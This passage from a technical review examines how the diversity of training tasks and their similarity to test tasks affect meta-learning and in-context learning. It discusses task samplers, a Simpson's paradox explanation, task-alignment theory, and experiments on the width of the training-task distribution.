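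Picking dissimilar classes for each task lowered accuracy for all six methods on *mini*ImageNet, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On *tiered*ImageNet it made little difference to most methods, though matching networks gained 1.9 points. The sampler changes which of *mini*ImageNet's 64 training classes appear together, avoiding groups that are hard to tell apart, but it can't add new classes. Kumar and colleagues point out that dissimilar classes are easier for methods that compare embeddings. A network that only has to separate a dog from a teapot and a bus gets little practice at fine distinctions.

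One reported result is hard to believe. With five support examples, MAML trained on a single sine wave had a lower error on new waves than MAML trained on all the training waves (0.79 against 0.94). A network that sees only one wave can memorize it and has no reason to use the support set, and in classification the same restriction severely hurt performance. Perhaps the sampler did not keep the wave fixed during training.

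### Does Simpson's paradox explain the results?

Kumar and colleagues explain their results by Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. A small example shows the mechanism. Two groups of three points each follow a line with slope +1. One group is centred at $(-c, c)$ and the other at $(c, -c)$, and in both the inputs are the centre and one unit either side. A single line fitted to all six points has slope

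$$\frac{2/3 - c^2}{2/3 + c^2}.$$

When the groups are close together ($c = 0.5$), the slope is +0.45. When they are far apart ($c = 2$), it is −0.71, which is the wrong sign for both groups. They argue that, in the same way, a network that is too small or badly optimised fits similar tasks well but learns a misleading compromise when the tasks are far apart.

Unlike a single regression line, a meta-learner can identify which group a point belongs to. If each group were a task, the support set would show which line applies, and the model could adapt to it. The paradox therefore applies only to a model that makes little use of its support set or can't adapt far enough. Kumar and colleagues support the explanation with toy regressions, not with measurements on their trained networks. If the explanation were right, a larger network should benefit more from dissimilar tasks, and training error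 should rise with diversity.

The explanation also fits their table badly. They credit MetaOptNet's support vector machine with making it robust to diverse tasks, but MetaOptNet lost 6.8 points on *mini*ImageNet when the sampler kept updating its class embeddings during training, the largest loss of the six methods. The sampler with a single task was also among the worst, which should not have happened if similar tasks were easier to learn from. Class coverage explains more of the pattern, since the repeated batch contains most of the classes, the single task contains five, and the diverse samplers add no new ones.

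Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning*, ran a similar comparison with more samplers and found that no sampler was best in every setting. On *mini*ImageNet, the repeated batch beat uniform sampling for MAML by only 0.07 points, and on Omniglot uniform sampling was best. When MAML was trained on *mini*ImageNet and tested on bird classification, accuracy levelled off too early with a low-diversity sampler, and rose and then fell with the sampler that favours hard tasks. They conclude that diversity alone can't identify good tasks, and propose a sampler that learns to weight tasks by their diversity, entropy and difficulty.

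### Similarity to the test tasks

A sampler that seeks diversity also changes how much the training tasks resemble the test tasks, and this resemblance may matter more than diversity. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, studied networks that judge whether a five-second recording of ground motion contains an earthquake. Their 243 tasks combine simulated signals with real noise, and each task uses its own simulator settings. They measured how similar the tasks were by training a separate network on each one and comparing the networks' internal representations. They used the 102 tasks that clustered apart from the rest as one test set, and 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings as a second.

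Myren and colleagues then trained meta-learners in two ways, either picking training tasks uniformly or giving every branch of the similarity tree equal weight, so that no cluster of near-identical tasks dominated. The balanced sampling did worse on the simulated test tasks but better on the real recordings. Balancing had shifted training towards tasks less like the test tasks in the simulated case, and more like them in the real one. The researchers therefore attribute the gains to training on tasks similar to the test tasks, not to diversity.

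Two test sets are weak evidence for a general rule, and the number of training tasks never varied. The similarity measure is also imperfect. The real recordings scored as moderately similar to the simulated ones, but the networks adapted to them more slowly than that score would suggest.

A theory of in-context linear regression makes the same point exactly. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* uses the linear-attention model of Lu and colleagues, but lets the weight vectors vary more in some directions than in others. The covariance matrix $C_{\text{train}}$ describes this variation for the training tasks and $C_{\text{test}}$ for the test tasks. The error on new tasks is then a sum of two terms, and only one of them depends on the directions in which the test tasks vary:

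$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(C_{\text{test}}\, K\right).$$

The matrix $K$ has the same principal directions as $C_{\text{train}}$ in reverse order, so it is largest where the training tasks varied least. It also depends on the number of tasks, the sequence length and the noise, because these limit how much of $C_{\text{train}}$ the model can learn.

Replacing $K$ with the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$ gives a simpler measure that shows the idea. Take two directions in which the training tasks have variances 1.8 and 0.2:

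| Variances of the test tasks | $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$ |
|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 (same as training) | 1.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 4.6 |

The total variance is 2 in every row, so the tasks are equally large on average, but mismatched directions make the measure more than four times as high. The easiest test uses only the training distribution's strongest direction, and it is easier than testing on the training distribution itself.

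In a small transformer with ordinary attention, the full measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with error across test distributions. The simple version reached 0.96.

In this theory, adding distinct training tasks does not always help. The error falls steadily as the number of tasks grows if the test tasks match the training tasks, but it can fall and then rise, or rise from the start, if the test tasks lie in a direction that the training tasks rarely use. One likely reason is that each additional direction the model learns to use also lets more noise from the examples into its answers, and learning that direction has no benefit if the test task doesn't lie in it.

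Training on the test distribution isn't always best. In the theory, when there are few distinct training tasks, it can be better to concentrate them in fewer directions than the test tasks use, because the model then learns the most important directions well instead of learning all of them badly. The advantage disappears once there are enough training tasks to cover every direction.

Here the number of tasks is fixed, so spreading them out leaves fewer for each direction. In the earlier calculation, widening the task distribution helped precisely when tasks were scarce, but the widened tasks there were additional ones.

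### Variation that tasks do not share

*Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization* (Datta, Hengartner and colleagues, 2025) uses another linear model to study what happens when tasks differ in ways that have nothing in common. Each task has 100 regression coefficients. Most of the variation between tasks lies in ten directions that all tasks share, with variance 1 in each. The other 90 directions each have variance $v$, which the paper uses as its measure of diversity. The learner estimates the ten shared directions from 100 training tasks with 50 examples each, then fits a new task from 70 examples.

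| $v$ | Share of variance in the ten shared directions | $R^2$ on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 85% | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 53% | 0.73 |
| 0.20 | 36% | 0.65 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. A variance of 0.2 in each of 90 directions adds up to 18, compared with 10 for the shared part. At that variance, the learner recovered almost nothing of the shared directions.

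Larger $v$ also increases the total variance of the tasks, so Datta and colleagues ran a control with the total fixed at 11.8. Predictions were about equally good with 85% and 42% of the variance in shared directions, and much worse with 17%. The number of shared directions also changed, from ten to five to two, so the control doesn't fully isolate the effect of the percentage.

These results are weaker evidence against diverse training than they seem, because the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Raising $v$ makes the training tasks less informative, but it also makes every new task harder, since the learner must estimate the unshared part from 70 examples. The experiment doesn't show whether diverse training would hurt on a fixed set of test tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind did help in a separate experiment with $v = 0.02$, where raising the number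 of training tasks from 100 to 2,000 improved both the estimate of the shared directions and the predictions.

### How wide must the training tasks be?

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* varies the spread of the training tasks while keeping the test the same. Each task is a ten-dimensional weight vector of length 1, so the tasks are points on a sphere. Training tasks come only from a cap around one pole. The cap's half-angle sets the spread, with 90 degrees covering half the sphere and 180 degrees all of it. Every sequence gets a new task, so the number of tasks is practically unlimited.

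When the cap was narrower than about 120 degrees, the transformer did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. From about 120 degrees, it did equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where it had no training tasks. With noisy labels, this threshold rose to about 135 degrees. The best possible predictor for a given cap never guesses a weight vector outside that cap, so a transformer that does well outside the cap has not learned that predictor.

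The specialised transformers beat ordinary least squares inside their own cap when there were few examples, because they had learned roughly where the answer would be. A narrow task distribution is therefore a good choice if the test tasks are certain to lie within it.

The angle makes the transfer look more impressive than it is. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a 120-degree cap covers 94% of the sphere and a 135-degree cap covers 99%. The average weight vector in a 120-degree cap has a length of 0.04, compared with 0.26 for half the sphere. By the time the transformer generalises, the average of its training tasks is hard to distinguish from the average of the full set.

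To compare the effects of task spread and task number, the study also trained 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 fixed tasks from caps of twelve different widths. With too few tasks, the models fitted only the training tasks. With many tasks, they handled new tasks from the same cap if it was narrow, and from the whole sphere if it was wide. The number of tasks a model needs therefore depends on how widely they are spread.

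### Adding tasks and rearranging them

The sampler studies don't contradict the gains from task augmentation, because samplers only choose among existing classes. Kumar and colleagues had many classes to choose from, whereas augmentation such as task mixing helps most when there are few. Rotation creates new classes, which a sampler can't do. Query CutMix creates no new tasks, so results about samplers have little bearing on it.

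The alignment results help explain why the added tasks sometimes fail to help. Rotated classes were a poor substitute for real ones on FC100, whose test classes come from new categories, probably because rotation produces little of the variation that separates categories. Strongly augmenting photographs even lowered accuracy on Omniglot's characters.

An exact symmetry avoids this risk because it produces only tasks that the test could contain. Flipping the signs of the labels, for example, would extend a 90-degree cap, which is too narrow by itself, to the whole sphere without adding any tasks from outside the sphere. Nobody knows the equivalent directions for photographs, so the only practical check is accuracy on held-out tasks that resemble the ones the model will eventually face. Validation on more photographs, for example, would not have revealed the harm to Omniglot.
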